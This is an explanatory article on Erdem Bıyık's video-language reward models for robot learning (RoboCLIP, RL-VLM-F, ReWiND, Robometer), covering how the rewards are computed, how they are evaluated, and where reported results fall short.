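# Erdem Bıyık's video-language reward models for robots: RoboCLIP, ReWiND and Robometer

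## Rewards for robots and the human labels behind them

A robot reward model is a program that takes a recording of a robot at work and returns a number for how well the task is going. Robots that learn by trial and error need these numbers. People have mostly supplied them separately for each task, by writing formulas, recording examples and judging the robot's attempts. In recent years, many research groups have tried to use large neural networks already trained on images, video and text to do part of this work. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) surveys 114 such methods.

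Erdem Bıyık, a roboticist at the University of Southern California, has co-written several video-language reward models for robots, including RoboCLIP, ReWiND and Robometer. These three differ in how much human input they still need. RoboCLIP (2023) scores a video of the robot by how closely it matches a sentence or a single example video. ReWiND (2025) estimates how much of a task the robot has completed, even when it has only a written instruction for that task. Robometer (2026) also learns from comparisons between whole attempts, so it can use failed ones.

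Bıyık joined the university in August 2023 and leads its Learning and Interactive Robot Autonomy Lab, or Lira Lab, according to *Once is enough*, a university news article by Hardesty (2023). Earlier, at Stanford, Bıyık worked on robots that learn what people want by showing them several attempts and recording which they prefer. Bıyık is fifth of eight authors on *RoboCLIP*, by Sontakke, Zhang and colleagues, and seventh of eight on *ReWiND*, by Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025). On *Robometer*, by Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), Bıyık is sixteenth of seventeen and one of three authors credited equally for advising.

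### Policy, rollout and reward

Take a robot arm that has to lift a cup. Its policy is the program that turns what the arm observes, such as camera images and the position of its gripper, into the next movement. One recorded attempt is a rollout. At each step of the rollout the robot receives a reward, and the usual goal is to make the total as large as possible:

R(rollout) = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T

where r₁ is the reward at the first step and T is the number of steps. Training changes the policy so that rollouts with a high total become more likely.

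The obvious reward for this task is the height of the cup above the table. Sontakke and colleagues use a very similar example, lifting an object off the ground, and point out that the height is hard to obtain without full information about the scene. A simulator stores the position of every object, so a formula can look the height up. A camera over a real table records only pixels, so somebody has to add a tracking system to measure the height. Height is also an incomplete measure of success, since an upside-down cup that has spilled its coffee scores as well as a full one at the same height.

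People who write such formulas usually fix them by trial and error. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) examined how researchers had designed rewards for self-driving cars. All eight author teams that described their process had written a weighted sum, then adjusted the weights or terms by hand until the learned driving satisfied them. For some tasks, it is unclear how to begin writing a formula. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of scrambling an egg. The work also starts over with each new task, which is a growing problem now that single policies attempt many tasks.

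Learning from rewards in this way is called reinforcement learning. Imitation learning uses no reward. Instead, a person demonstrates the task, and the policy learns to produce the same actions in the same situations. Inverse reinforcement learning falls between the two, inferring a reward from demonstrations and then training a policy on it. The boundaries between these terms are loose. Bıyık's doctoral thesis, *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022), keeps "imitation learning" for methods that copy the policy directly, while the RoboCLIP paper uses the term for any method that starts from a demonstration. The paper therefore calls RoboCLIP an imitation method, although its policies learn by reinforcement.

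Reinforcement learning can run online or offline. In online learning, the robot attempts a task, the reward model scores the attempt, the policy is updated, and the robot tries again. This takes robot time and often requires a person to reset the scene between attempts. In offline learning, the policy learns from a fixed set of recordings without moving the robot, but it cannot learn the results of actions that are missing from the recordings. ReWiND trains offline first, then online.

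Rewards also differ in how often they arrive. A sparse reward for a five-step lift might be 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, with credit only at the end. If early attempts never get the cup off the table, every rollout scores zero and the policy can't learn which attempts came closer. A dense reward, such as 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1.0, also gives credit for reaching and grasping. RoboCLIP uses a sparse reward, while ReWiND and Robometer use dense ones.

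### What people supply, and what it costs them

Besides the hand-written formula, a reward can rest on four other kinds of human input: demonstrations, comparisons, progress scores and success signals.

A demonstration records what to do at every moment, but giving one is tedious. Somebody has to steer the robot arm by remote control or push it through the motion, and Sontakke and colleagues describe expert operators collecting thousands of recordings. Bıyık also argues that human demonstrations are rarely close to the best possible, because arms with many joints are awkward to steer and because people have limits and habits. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier research suggesting that people want an autonomous car to drive more timidly than they do themselves, so a car that copied their driving would not drive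 the way they want.

Comparisons take less human effort. A person watches two attempts side by side and picks the better one. In experiments by Christiano and colleagues, contractors compared clips one to two seconds long and took three to five seconds per answer on average. Each task needed several hundred to several thousand answers, or 30 minutes to five hours of human time.

A progress score, assigned by a person or a rule, measures how much of the task is done at a given frame, from 0 to 1. A successful demonstration can be scored from the recording alone by giving frame t out of T the score t/T, assuming that the work advances evenly. This rule doesn't work for failed attempts, where progress can go up and down, as when a cup rises, slips and rises again. In the Robometer paper, Liang and colleagues call progress labels for failed attempts ill-defined and costly to produce.

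A success signal, a yes or no on whether the task is done, is the easiest single judgement for a person to give. But online training needs one for every attempt, so a person has to be present for as long as the robot practises.

### From comparisons to a reward

A list of preferences does not yet give a number to train on. The standard bridge assumes that each rollout has a hidden total reward R, and that people choose the better rollout more reliably the larger the gap:

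P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

Suppose the reward model gives R(A) = 2 and R(B) = 1. Then exp(2) ≈ 7.39 and exp(1) ≈ 2.72, so the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 7.39 / 10.11, or about 73%. Equal rewards would give 50%, and a gap of 3 would give 95%. Training penalizes the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the person's actual choice, which is about 0.31 if the person picked A and 1.31 if the person picked B. If the person picked B, training lowers R(A) and raises R(B). After many answers, the rewards settle at the values that best predict people's choices.

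This is the Bradley-Terry model from statistics. Christiano and colleagues compare it to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' points predicts who will win. They also assumed a 10% chance that the viewer answers at random, because people sometimes make mistakes even when the right answer is obvious. The model depends only on the difference between the rewards, so rewards of 102 and 101 predict exactly the same choices as 2 and 1. Comparisons can therefore rank rollouts, but they can't establish which reward value means "done".

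Preference labels also convey little information. Sontakke and colleagues argue, as part of their case for RoboCLIP, that a single preference conveys less than a dense reward, so people must answer many questions before the robot has a useful reward. Bıyık and colleagues note that a choice between two rollouts carries at most one bit of information. Even ten rollouts can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, so sorting them can take at least 22 such choices from a viewer who never errs.

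Bıyık's earlier work tried to learn more from each question put to a person. The method in the 2020 paper starts with demonstrations to get a rough idea of the reward, then picks the comparisons that should most reduce the remaining uncertainty. It also avoids questions that seem informative but that nobody can answer, such as whether a car should merge at 24.9 or 25.1 miles per hour. This makes labelling more efficient, but a person still has to do some for every new task. The video-language reward models aim to reduce that remaining work by using what a network has already learned from other people's videos and captions.

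### Embeddings

A video and a sentence can be compared through their embeddings, the lists of numbers a network uses to represent them. Training on matched pairs, such as videos and their captions, brings the embeddings in each pair close together and leaves unrelated ones further apart. A common way to measure closeness is to multiply two embeddings entry by entry and add up the results.

In an invented example with two-number embeddings, the sentence "robot lifting a cup" is (0.9, 0.1), a video of a lift is (0.8, 0.2), and a video of the arm shoving the cup sideways is (0.2, 0.9). Each video's score is the sum of the products of its numbers and the sentence's matching numbers. The lift scores 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74, and the shove scores 0.18 + 0.09 = 0.27. The lift gets the higher score without anyone measuring the cup's height. Real embeddings are much longer; ReWiND's instruction embeddings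 have 384 numbers.

RoboCLIP uses this kind of product directly as its reward. ReWiND feeds embeddings of the images and the instruction into a small additional network, which learns to predict progress from them. Both rewards depend on what the original training covered. If two motions differ in a way that matters for the task but have nearly the same embedding, they will get nearly the same reward.

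### Three tests of a reward model

The test that needs the least labeling checks whether the score rises from beginning to end in videos of successful attempts. The order of the frames provides the right answers, so the test needs no labels beyond the demonstrations. *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners* (2024) introduced value-order correlation, which compares the predicted scores with the order of the frames. Papers compute it as either Pearson's r or Spearman's ρ. Spearman's ρ is 1 whenever each score exceeds the last, but Pearson's r is 1 only if the scores also climb in a straight line. Scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9 at four evenly spaced frames give ρ = 1 but r ≈ 0.90. For both, 0 means no relation and −1 a perfect reversal.

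In a harder test, the model must score a failure below a near-success and a near-success below a success. Zhang and colleagues illustrate a correct result with average scores of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, and measure the agreement with Spearman's ρ. Robometer uses Kendall's τ, which is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. If a model swaps the near-success and the success but ranks the failure correctly, ρ is 0.5 and τ is 0.33, so figures from the two papers are not directly comparable. This test also takes more human effort, because someone or something has to establish how good each rollout was.

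A model can do perfectly on the first test and as badly as possible on the second. Suppose that its score has come to follow the height of the gripper, which in successful demonstrations rises together with the cup. An empty gripper rises a little faster. The invented scores might be:

| Rollout | 25% of the video | 50% | 75% | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success: the cup goes up and stays up | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
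| Near-success: the cup slips out just before the end | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| Failure: the gripper closes beside the cup and rises empty | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.66 | 0.88 |

The first test uses only the top row, where the scores rise linearly, so r and ρ are both 1. In the ranking test, the order is exactly reversed, so ρ and τ are both −1. A policy trained on these scores would get the most reward by leaving the cup alone.

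The survey by Liang and colleagues points out that any score that rises with time passes the frame-order test, whether or not it tracks the task. When Liang and colleagues trained a version of Robometer on progress alone, it reached 0.93 on that test but only 0.31 on the ranking, using robot videos from outside its training data. *Position*, a paper by Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) that calls for more recordings of bad robot behaviour, shows a robot pouring nuts from a cup onto a plate and spilling some outside it. The scores from a ReWiND model they had trained, and from a version of GPT-5 prompted to judge the frames, kept rising during the spill.

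Clumsy early attempts are even harder to rank. *Rewarding DINO* (2026), which describes another learned reward model, reports that the model's rewards agree much less with the true rewards on random movements than on expert ones, because the true rewards of random movements are so close together. But a policy that learns from scratch starts with random movements, so that is when it most needs guidance.

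The last test is to train a policy on the reward and count how often it succeeds. This is the result people want from a reward model, but it is slow and expensive to obtain on a real robot. It is also hard to interpret because, as the survey points out, it depends on the reward model, the learning algorithm and the control system together. A poor policy can still fail when the reward is good, and a mediocre reward can seem good if the policy was already nearly competent.

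## RoboCLIP: scoring a robot's video with a pretrained model

RoboCLIP uses a pretrained network called S3D to compare each of the robot's attempts with the sentence or example video. S3D learned from HowTo100M, a collection of short clips of people doing everyday activities, paired with text describing them. The clips include no robot manipulation, and Sontakke and colleagues did not train S3D any further. They hoped that because the clips showed so many different people, rooms and camera angles, S3D would represent the activity in a video regardless of who was performing it.

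### From video to reward

An episode, meaning one complete attempt, lasts 128 steps. The software saves an image at each step, then keeps only 32 of them, because S3D learned from 32-frame clips. It crops these to 250 by 250 pixels, and S3D turns the resulting clip into an embedding, v. S3D also turns the task description into an embedding, d, using its text encoder for a sentence and its video encoder for a video. The reward is then:

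r_t = 0 at every step before the last

r_T = d · v at the last step

The dot stands for the scalar product, the measure of closeness used in the cup example.

Suppose the sentence "robot closing green drawer" has the embedding (0.6, 0.8). In one attempt, the arm waves above the table, and the video's embedding is (0.5, 0.1). The robot receives 127 zeros and then 0.30 + 0.08 = 0.38. In another attempt, the arm pushes the drawer most of the way in, and the video's embedding is (0.5, 0.6). The robot receives 127 zeros and then 0.30 + 0.48 = 0.78. Although the reward is sparse, an unfinished attempt can still receive more than one that makes no progress.

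A standard reinforcement learning algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), then updates the policy. PPO makes actions more likely if they led to more reward than predicted, and less likely if they led to less. If the prediction was 0.58, the push scored 0.20 above it and the wave 0.20 below. A single number for 128 actions doesn't show which of them moved the drawer, so PPO needs many episodes to identify them. It also needs S3D to rank the episodes correctly, because the robot would have learned to wave if S3D had scored the wave above the push.

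Only the reward came from images. The policy received the simulator's true state, such as the exact positions of objects, which a robot in a real kitchen would have to estimate.

### What RoboCLIP learned to do

Sontakke and colleagues first checked whether S3D could distinguish between tasks in Meta-World, a simulated set of tabletop tasks for a robot arm. They collected ten videos per task, some better than others, scored them with S3D using several task descriptions, and correlated the scores with the true reward. For each task, the correct description gave the highest correlation. The published chart covers four descriptions, including those for opening and closing the same drawer.

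They then trained policies from text alone on three Meta-World tasks: closing a drawer, closing a door and pressing a button. The policies learned all three without receiving the true reward, but someone still had to find descriptions that fitted the videos given to S3D. The description for the door was "robot closing black box", presumably because that suited the look of the simulated door better than the word "door" did.

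A text description works only if the scene resembles something S3D has learned to match with text. Franka Kitchen, a simulated kitchen with a different arm, did not, so Sontakke and colleagues supplied one video of a robot doing each task. The policies learned to move a kettle, slide a cabinet open and open a hinged cabinet. Because similarity to a video rewards the style of a movement along with its result, they also copied how the robot in the video moved. In the sliding-cabinet video, the robot made a wide circular swing. The trained arm swung the same way, missed the cabinet and had to readjust. In the hinged-cabinet video, the robot twirled its wrist. The trained arm twirled too, missed the handle, and opened the door by pushing near the hinge.

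The example need not show a robot at all. For three more Meta-World experiments, the team used stock animations of a hand pressing a red button and opening a green drawer, and a phone video of a person opening the fridge in their lab's kitchen. They also tried to build an example for a task that nobody had recorded:

d = video of a robot pressing a button − text "red button" + text "green drawer"

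The subtraction is meant to remove the button and keep the pushing motion, so that the sum describes pushing a drawer. The arm learned to close the drawer better with rewards from this edited embedding than with rewards from the text alone. The resulting policy also scored higher than one trained on the simulator's dense reward.

On harder tasks, such as pushing a coffee cup or turning on a faucet, the arm sometimes reached the object but didn't finish. Sontakke and colleagues then fine-tuned the policy on one robot demonstration that included both images and actions. This raised the true reward by about 200%, and the arm went on to complete the tasks it had partly done. Fine-tuning needs only one such demonstration per task, but using a sentence or a phone video was supposed to make this kind of human labeling unnecessary.

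### Two to three times better than what?

The paper's main claim is that RoboCLIP performs two to three times better "zero-shot" than other imitation methods. "Zero-shot" here means that the policy has had no training on the true reward, though it has already practised the task at length. The charts behind the claim show true reward per episode rather than success rate, so a doubled score does not mean that the robot succeeds twice as often.

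The other methods were generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) and adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL). Both train a network to distinguish the demonstration from the robot's attempts, and reward the robot when the two become hard to tell apart. Each received one demonstration, as a record of the simulator's true states instead of a video. Sontakke and colleagues consider this unfair to RoboCLIP, whose reward had to come from pixels. But they also say that GAIL and AIRL need a lot of data, and in the kitchen, robots trained with them mostly failed to touch the objects. The comparison is good evidence that a pretrained video network helps when there is only one demonstration, but little evidence of what would happen with fifty.

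RoboCLIP got better results from one demonstration video than from two or four, so recording more examples doesn't necessarily make its reward more reliable. Sontakke and colleagues suspect the results worsen because the scalar product blends the videos' embeddings. For example, if two demonstrations of the same task had the embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1), their average would be (0.5, 0.5). A perfect copy of either one would score 0.5, while a video halfway between them, at (0.71, 0.71), would score 0.71, even though it may not show a successful attempt.

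In another experiment, the team replaced S3D with CLIP, a network that matches single images to text, and scored only the last image of each episode. This gave the robot no useful signal, which they attribute to the lack of information about motion. One image is enough to judge a pose, however. *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) used CLIP rewards to teach a simulated humanoid most of the poses that the researchers tried, and larger CLIP models worked much better.

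### Testing the reward itself

All of RoboCLIP's results came from simulators. Sontakke and colleagues trained policies for a fixed number of steps without the true task reward, but then used that reward to pick the best saved version. They acknowledge that a real robot has no such reward, so a person would have to monitor its progress. The published scores are those of the best version, which RoboCLIP's own reward might not have picked.

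In 2025, Zhang and colleagues, three of whom (Sontakke, Jesse Zhang and Bıyık) had also worked on RoboCLIP, tested its reward directly. They gave RoboCLIP written instructions for 17 Meta-World tasks and found a correlation of 0.01 between its scores and progress through successful demonstrations. They then had it score two failures, two near-successes and two successes for each task, recorded while other policies were learning. The correlation with the correct order was 0.00. On videos of a real two-armed robot, the correlation with progress was 0.04.

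A reasonable defence of the first figure is that RoboCLIP scores an episode only once, at the end, and nobody trained S3D to produce a number that rises as a task advances. A model could give useless scores halfway through a video and still score the best complete video highest.

This defence is much weaker for the second figure, because PPO needs an end-of-episode score that separates better attempts from worse ones, as in the example of the wave and the push. Zhang and colleagues ranked average rewards, which may include scores for unfinished videos, so the test may not have matched RoboCLIP's intended use exactly. They also used only text, and RoboCLIP works best with a video, but text was one of the two kinds of input that the original paper had advertised. The lack of robot training cannot explain the whole failure either, since Google's Gemini reached 0.32 on the same ranking when prompted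 to estimate progress, without any training on these tasks.

The two papers do not directly contradict each other. Of the three tasks that RoboCLIP learned from text in 2023, only closing the door was among the 17. The average can also be zero if the model gets the ranking right on some tasks and backwards on others. RoboCLIP could evidently teach a few tasks from a sentence, but a user had no reason to expect it to work on a new one.

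Later work suggests that the weakness came more from S3D than from scoring whole episodes. *MVR* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaced S3D with a newer video model and added its end-of-episode score to the true task reward. Across ten Meta-World tasks, this version of RoboCLIP succeeded 51% of the time on average, compared with 44% for the same learning algorithm with the true reward alone. It did much better at pushing an object past a wall (60% against 10%), but never succeeded at hammering or at pulling with a stick, where the algorithm with the true reward alone succeeded 20% and 10% of the time. With only five training runs per task, these differences are uncertain. This version also still used the true reward, which RoboCLIP was supposed to make unnecessary.

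*Human Preference Modeling Using Visual Motion Prediction Improves Robot Skill Learning* (2026) tests RoboReward, a much larger model trained on robot videos with reward labels. RoboReward also gives one score per episode, from 1 to 5. The robot learned to open a microwave in Franka Kitchen better with RoboReward than with a plain success signal, but worse than with any of the methods that gave a reward at each step.

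In December 2023, before any of these tests, Bıyık told Hardesty that the most impressive thing was getting robots "to do something" from a single video or description, and that RoboCLIP had performed well "out of the box". The first remark is modest, and the experiments support it. The second is fair if it means that S3D needed no extra training, but too generous if it means that a user could type a sentence and expect a working policy, because the researchers had used the true reward to find the working policies. Hardesty's article makes clear that the robots were simulated.

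### RL-VLM-F: asking which image is better

Bıyık was also fifth of seven authors on *RL-VLM-F* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024), which kept the written task description but dropped similarity scores. The method, short for reinforcement learning from vision-language model feedback, prompts a general-purpose vision-language model to choose which of two images is closer to the goal. It learns a reward from these choices, as older methods did from human comparisons.

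Training starts with a random policy and a random reward network. The software stores images of the robot as it acts, then picks random pairs of them and prompts the vision-language model in two stages. The model first describes each image and any difference in how well they achieve the goal. It then receives this analysis and must answer 0 if the first image is better, 1 if the second is, or −1 if it can't tell. The software discards the −1 answers and trains the reward network on the rest, using the Bradley-Terry formula. It also recalculates the reward for everything the robot has already done, and the cycle repeats. For a new task, a person changes only the description of the goal.

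Wang and colleagues allowed the model to answer up to 20,000 questions per Meta-World task. Christiano and colleagues found that human contractors took three to five seconds per answer, so 20,000 answers would take 17 to 28 hours of human work.

They tested the method on seven simulated tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, three Meta-World tasks, folding a cloth, straightening a rope and moving a glass of water without spilling. It beat every other image-based reward they tried on every task. One of those rewards was the text version of RoboCLIP, which did poorly on all three Meta-World tasks. Another used the same vision-language model but asked it to rate a single image from 0 to 1. For the drawer-opening task, most of the ratings were 0, so the reward network learned to predict 0 everywhere and gave the robot nothing to learn from. Comparing two images avoids this problem because one can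 be better even when both are bad.

Wang and colleagues also trained policies on correct preference labels, computed from each simulator's own reward formula. The vision-language model's answers worked as well or better on all seven tasks except folding the cloth. They worked better on sweeping a cube into a hole, probably because the formula, and therefore the "correct" labels, also gave credit for grasping the cube, which the task did not require.

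This performance did not require very accurate answers from the model. For every task the model was right more often than wrong, but it made more mistakes when the two images showed similar progress. The learned reward was also noisy and dipped many times during a perfect attempt. In two of the three Meta-World tasks, it still peaked where the task was most complete, and that was enough to train a policy.

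The researchers gave the method some help. They made the robot invisible in the Meta-World images so that the model would focus on the object, whereas RoboCLIP's videos showed the arm. They also started the gripper close to the object and moved the camera to give a clear view. As with RoboCLIP, the policies read the simulator's true state. The goal for the sweeping task, "to minimize the distance between the green cube and the hole", is almost a reward formula in words. A single image can't show how the robot reached that state, so the method suits tasks whose quality is visible in a snapshot.

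The experiments used Gemini Pro for six tasks and GPT-4V for the cloth task, where Gemini Pro did badly. Both models date from 2023, so the results do not show how well current models would answer the same questions. *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* (2025) later changed the method by training the policy directly on a vision-language model's preferences, without a reward network.

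RL-VLM-F needed no demonstrations or human comparisons, so it required less human labelling than RoboCLIP's video version. But it had to train a new reward network from scratch for each task while the robot was learning, which Zhang and colleagues named as one of the obstacles to using such methods in practice.

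## ReWiND: predicting progress on tasks described only in words

Unlike RL-VLM-F, ReWiND trains one reward model in advance and keeps it fixed while the robot practises. The name is short for "rewards without new demonstrations". To add a task, a person writes an instruction such as "close the window" and doesn't record a demonstration.

Training has three phases. In the first, Zhang and colleagues train the reward model on a small set of demonstrations from the robot's own workplace, about five for each of 15 to 20 tasks, and on about 350,000 recordings from Open-X, a public collection of data from many robots. In the second, the reward model scores every step of the local demonstrations, and a policy learns from them offline. In the third, the robot attempts the new task, the reward model scores each attempt against the instruction, and the policy improves online. The policy works from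 camera images, the robot's own position and the instruction. Unlike the policies in RoboCLIP and RL-VLM-F, it does not receive the simulator's true state.

### Turning successes into failures

At each frame, the reward model takes the video so far and the instruction, and returns a progress score. If a video of T frames matches the instruction, the target at frame t is t/T. If the video shows some other task, the target is 0 throughout. Training minimizes the squared errors:

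L_progress = Σ (R(video up to t, instruction) − t/T)² + Σ R(other video up to t, instruction)²

Both sums run over all the frames. At the fourth of ten frames, for example, the target for a matching video is 0.4, so a prediction of 0.7 adds 0.09 to the loss. The same prediction for a mismatched video adds 0.49. Without the second sum, the model could ignore the instruction and score any competent-looking movement highly.

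All the demonstrations are assumed to be successful, so this loss alone would never show the model a robot losing ground. Collecting failures would mean more work for the people giving demonstrations. Zhang and colleagues instead make imitation failures by playing part of a successful video backwards. The software picks a random frame, discards everything after it, and appends some of the preceding frames in reverse order. If a robot lifts a cup in ten frames, a split at frame 6 with three frames rewound gives:

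| Position in the new video | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original frame | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Target | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

The cup now goes up and comes down, and the target falls with it. A model that only counted frames would predict 0.9 at the end, where the target is 0.3. During training, each video has an 80% chance of being rewound. In a tenth of the rewound videos, only the last three frames run backwards, to resemble attempts that nearly succeed. Some rewound videos are physically impossible, but Zhang and colleagues argue that this should do no harm because the robot will never produce such a video.

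A more serious limit is that rewinding can only retrace a successful demonstration. It cannot produce failures such as an arm closing its gripper beside the cup and rising empty, or a spill like the one Tian and colleagues recorded.

### A small network on top of two frozen ones

Two existing networks prepare the input. DINOv2 turns each image into an embedding of 768 numbers, and MiniLM turns the instruction into a shorter embedding. Zhang and colleagues leave both networks unchanged during training because fine-tuning on so few demonstrations sometimes made the model worse at new tasks. They train only a small transformer, a network that combines a sequence of inputs, to predict progress from these embeddings. The transformer processes 16 frames per video.

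Transformers usually need a position marker on each input to register the order. With a marker on every frame, ReWiND's transformer could learn to predict progress of 0.5 at frame 8 of 16, whatever the image shows. But it needs some information about order, since a video of pushing can look much like a reversed video of pulling. Zhang and colleagues therefore mark only the first frame.

They also had a language model rephrase the instructions, adding four versions per task in simulation and nine on the real robot. This spares people from writing variants such as "shut the door" for "close the door".

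### Testing the rewards

For the main tests, Zhang and colleagues trained ReWiND on 20 Meta-World tasks, with five demonstrations each from a scripted controller. They tested it on 17 other tasks, which they chose because they had something in common with the training tasks. For example, the model was trained on demonstrations of opening a door and had to score videos of closing one.

They compared it with several earlier reward models. LIV-FT is LIV, a model trained on kitchen videos, further trained on the same 100 demonstrations. Video-Language Critic (VLC), also trained on those demonstrations, learns to score later frames higher than earlier ones. Generative value learning (GVL) prompts Gemini to estimate progress from shuffled frames. All figures below are Spearman's ρ, and the last column averages over four wordings of each instruction.

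| Reward model | Progress in successful videos | Ranking of outcomes | Progress with varied wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIV-FT | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| VLC | 0.62 | −0.18 | 0.60 |
| GVL | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.58 |
| ReWiND without Open-X | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| ReWiND | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.74 |

RoboCLIP scored about zero throughout. VLC's scores rose reasonably well during successes but tended to put failures, near-successes and successes in the wrong order, as in the invented gripper example.

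VLC and LIV-FT did not use the Open-X recordings, so the fairest comparison is with the version of ReWiND that also lacked them. That version was barely better than VLC on successful videos and slightly worse with varied wording, but far better at ranking outcomes. VLC's designers used thousands of demonstrations, so these results show its performance with 100 demonstrations rather than the best it can do.

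Removing one part of ReWiND at a time shows where the ranking ability comes from:

| Version | Progress in successful videos | Ranking of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Full ReWiND | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Without demonstrations from the target setting | 0.77 | 0.18 |
| Without Open-X | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Without rewinding | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| Without rephrased instructions | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| With position markers on every frame | 0.85 | 0.71 |

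Rewinding clearly helps, and removing the rephrased instructions hurts the model almost as much as removing rewinding. The local demonstrations matter most. Without them, the model can still follow the progress of a successful attempt but can hardly tell good attempts from bad ones, even though it trained on 350,000 recordings from elsewhere. Someone with a new robot or a new room should therefore expect to record new demonstrations. Adding position markers to every frame improves the model's score for following progress but worsens its score for telling good attempts from bad, which would make sense if the model had begun to count frames.

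These ablations cover only the scores. Zhang and colleagues did not train policies with the reduced versions, so the effect of rewinding on a robot's success rate remains unknown.

### Learning new tasks

Zhang and colleagues trained policies on eight of the 17 tasks, including closing a window, locking a door and sweeping an object into a hole. They chose tasks on which the pre-trained policy already behaved reasonably, which probably made success more likely than on randomly chosen tasks. After 100,000 steps of practice, ReWiND's policies succeeded 79% of the time, about twice as often as VLC's. The figure is an interquartile mean, which leaves out the best and worst quarters of the results, so six of the 24 training runs (three per task) could have failed completely without lowering it.

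The real robot was a pair of cheap arms on a table, filmed by two cameras. As a preliminary check, Zhang and colleagues had ReWiND score successful demonstrations of five tasks left out of the reward model's training. The correlation between its scores and progress was 0.91, compared with less than 0.6 for GVL, the next best.

They then gave the robot about an hour of practice on each of five tasks. The average success rate rose from 12% to 68% with ReWiND, and from 8% to 10% with VLC. Two of the tasks, separating a blue cup from an orange one and folding a blue towel, were familiar from the demonstrations. Zhang and colleagues count the other three as unseen:

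- opening a red trash bin surrounded by clutter
- putting an orange cup on a red plate that was further away than in the demonstrations
- putting the "fruit-colored object", which was the orange cup, in a box

However, the ReWiND paper's list of demonstrated tasks includes opening the red bin, putting the orange cup on the red plate and putting the orange cup in the box. The robot had to handle a changed scene, a longer reach or an indirect description, but the demonstrations already covered each basic task. The simulated tasks are a stronger test of learning from words alone, because their demonstrations covered opening the window and unlocking the door, but not closing the window or locking the door.

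### The work that remains

ReWiND can teach a robot a new task without new demonstrations, but it still needs an initial set of demonstrations from other tasks. For the real robot arms, Zhang and colleagues recorded 200, ten for each of 20 tasks. The reward model used half of them. The policy needed all 200 because it had turned out to be the weaker part of the system.

A person also has to stay with the robot while it practises, to reset the scene and report success. Each task took an hour of practice, or 50,000 steps, and since an attempt lasted at most 250 steps, that meant at least 200 attempts. Someone could probably record ten demonstrations of an eight-second task in less than an hour, but ten may not be enough for a robot to learn it. The pre-trained policy had ten demonstrations of each familiar task and still averaged only 12% success across the five tasks.

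Zhang and colleagues decided against automatically reporting success when predicted progress passed a threshold. The range of scores differs between unseen tasks, so no single threshold would work.

The success reports matter because they trigger a large bonus. In simulation, the robot receives 200 points for success and up to 1 point per step for progress, or at most 128 in an episode. Success also ends the episode, so without the bonus the robot could earn more by not finishing. Suppose progress rises evenly and the robot completes the task at step 60. It collects about 30 points for progress, but it would collect about 91 if it stopped at 0.9 progress and waited there until step 128. With the bonus, finishing is worth about 230. Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pixels*, warn of the same problem in general terms, using the example of a robot that hovers near the target instead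 of putting the object down. On the real arms, the bonus was 125 and the progress reward could reach 250, so the bonus was less dominant.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the bonus alone. In simulation, policies trained with only this sparse reward had success rates near zero, below even the pre-trained policy that had no further practice. Much of the learning must therefore have depended on the progress scores. But none of the experiments removed the bonus, so they don't show whether ReWiND's scores could train a policy without someone to confirm success. In Robohub's *Teaching robot policies without new demonstrations* (2025), two of the researchers, Jiahui Zhang and Jesse Zhang, said they wanted a future model to detect success itself. *SOLE-R1* (2026) describes an attempt at this harder problem, with a video-language model as the only source of reward.

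A university news article by Bovitz (2025), *Robots, Meet Your New Teacher*, exaggerates in describing a robot that learns "with no human input" after a single video. Bıyık's quoted remarks do not make that claim. Bıyık said that a model would be more familiar with videos of robots than of people, and could "easily see house chores being done with robots". The example was a series of short commands, such as dicing a tomato and then putting it in a pot, rather than cooking a whole dish.

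### Where ReWiND fails

ReWiND can give poor scores even to a successful attempt. Zhang and colleagues recorded the two arms picking up a sponge, passing it from one to the other and scrubbing a plate, but the predicted progress did not match the actual progress. Open-X contained similar instructions, but no recordings of robots with two arms. The sponge was also partly hidden from the camera. Because the image and language networks are frozen, ReWiND can learn little about details that they do not already represent.

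A good reward may also fail to help if the robot starts with a poor policy. On the real arms, the success of the first attempts strongly predicted how well the robot would learn, and ReWiND did not help policies that confidently did the wrong task. This is partly because Zhang and colleagues penalized departures from the pre-trained policy to keep the arms from moving randomly or dangerously. When they weakened the penalty, the robot could settle on poor shortcuts, such as pushing a cup along with its arm instead of picking it up.

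### Tests by other groups

Other researchers have mostly tested ReWiND on tasks for which it had training videos. Their results show how well its progress scores work in other settings but provide little evidence about unseen tasks.

Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) adopted both rewinding and the single position marker in *SARM*, a reward model that scores long tasks such as folding a T-shirt. They objected to ReWiND's t/T targets because one person may need far longer than another to flatten the shirt, so the same flat shirt can have a target anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8. In SARM, people mark where each stage of a demonstration begins and ends, and the targets follow the stages. This makes progress labels more consistent but requires more human labelling.

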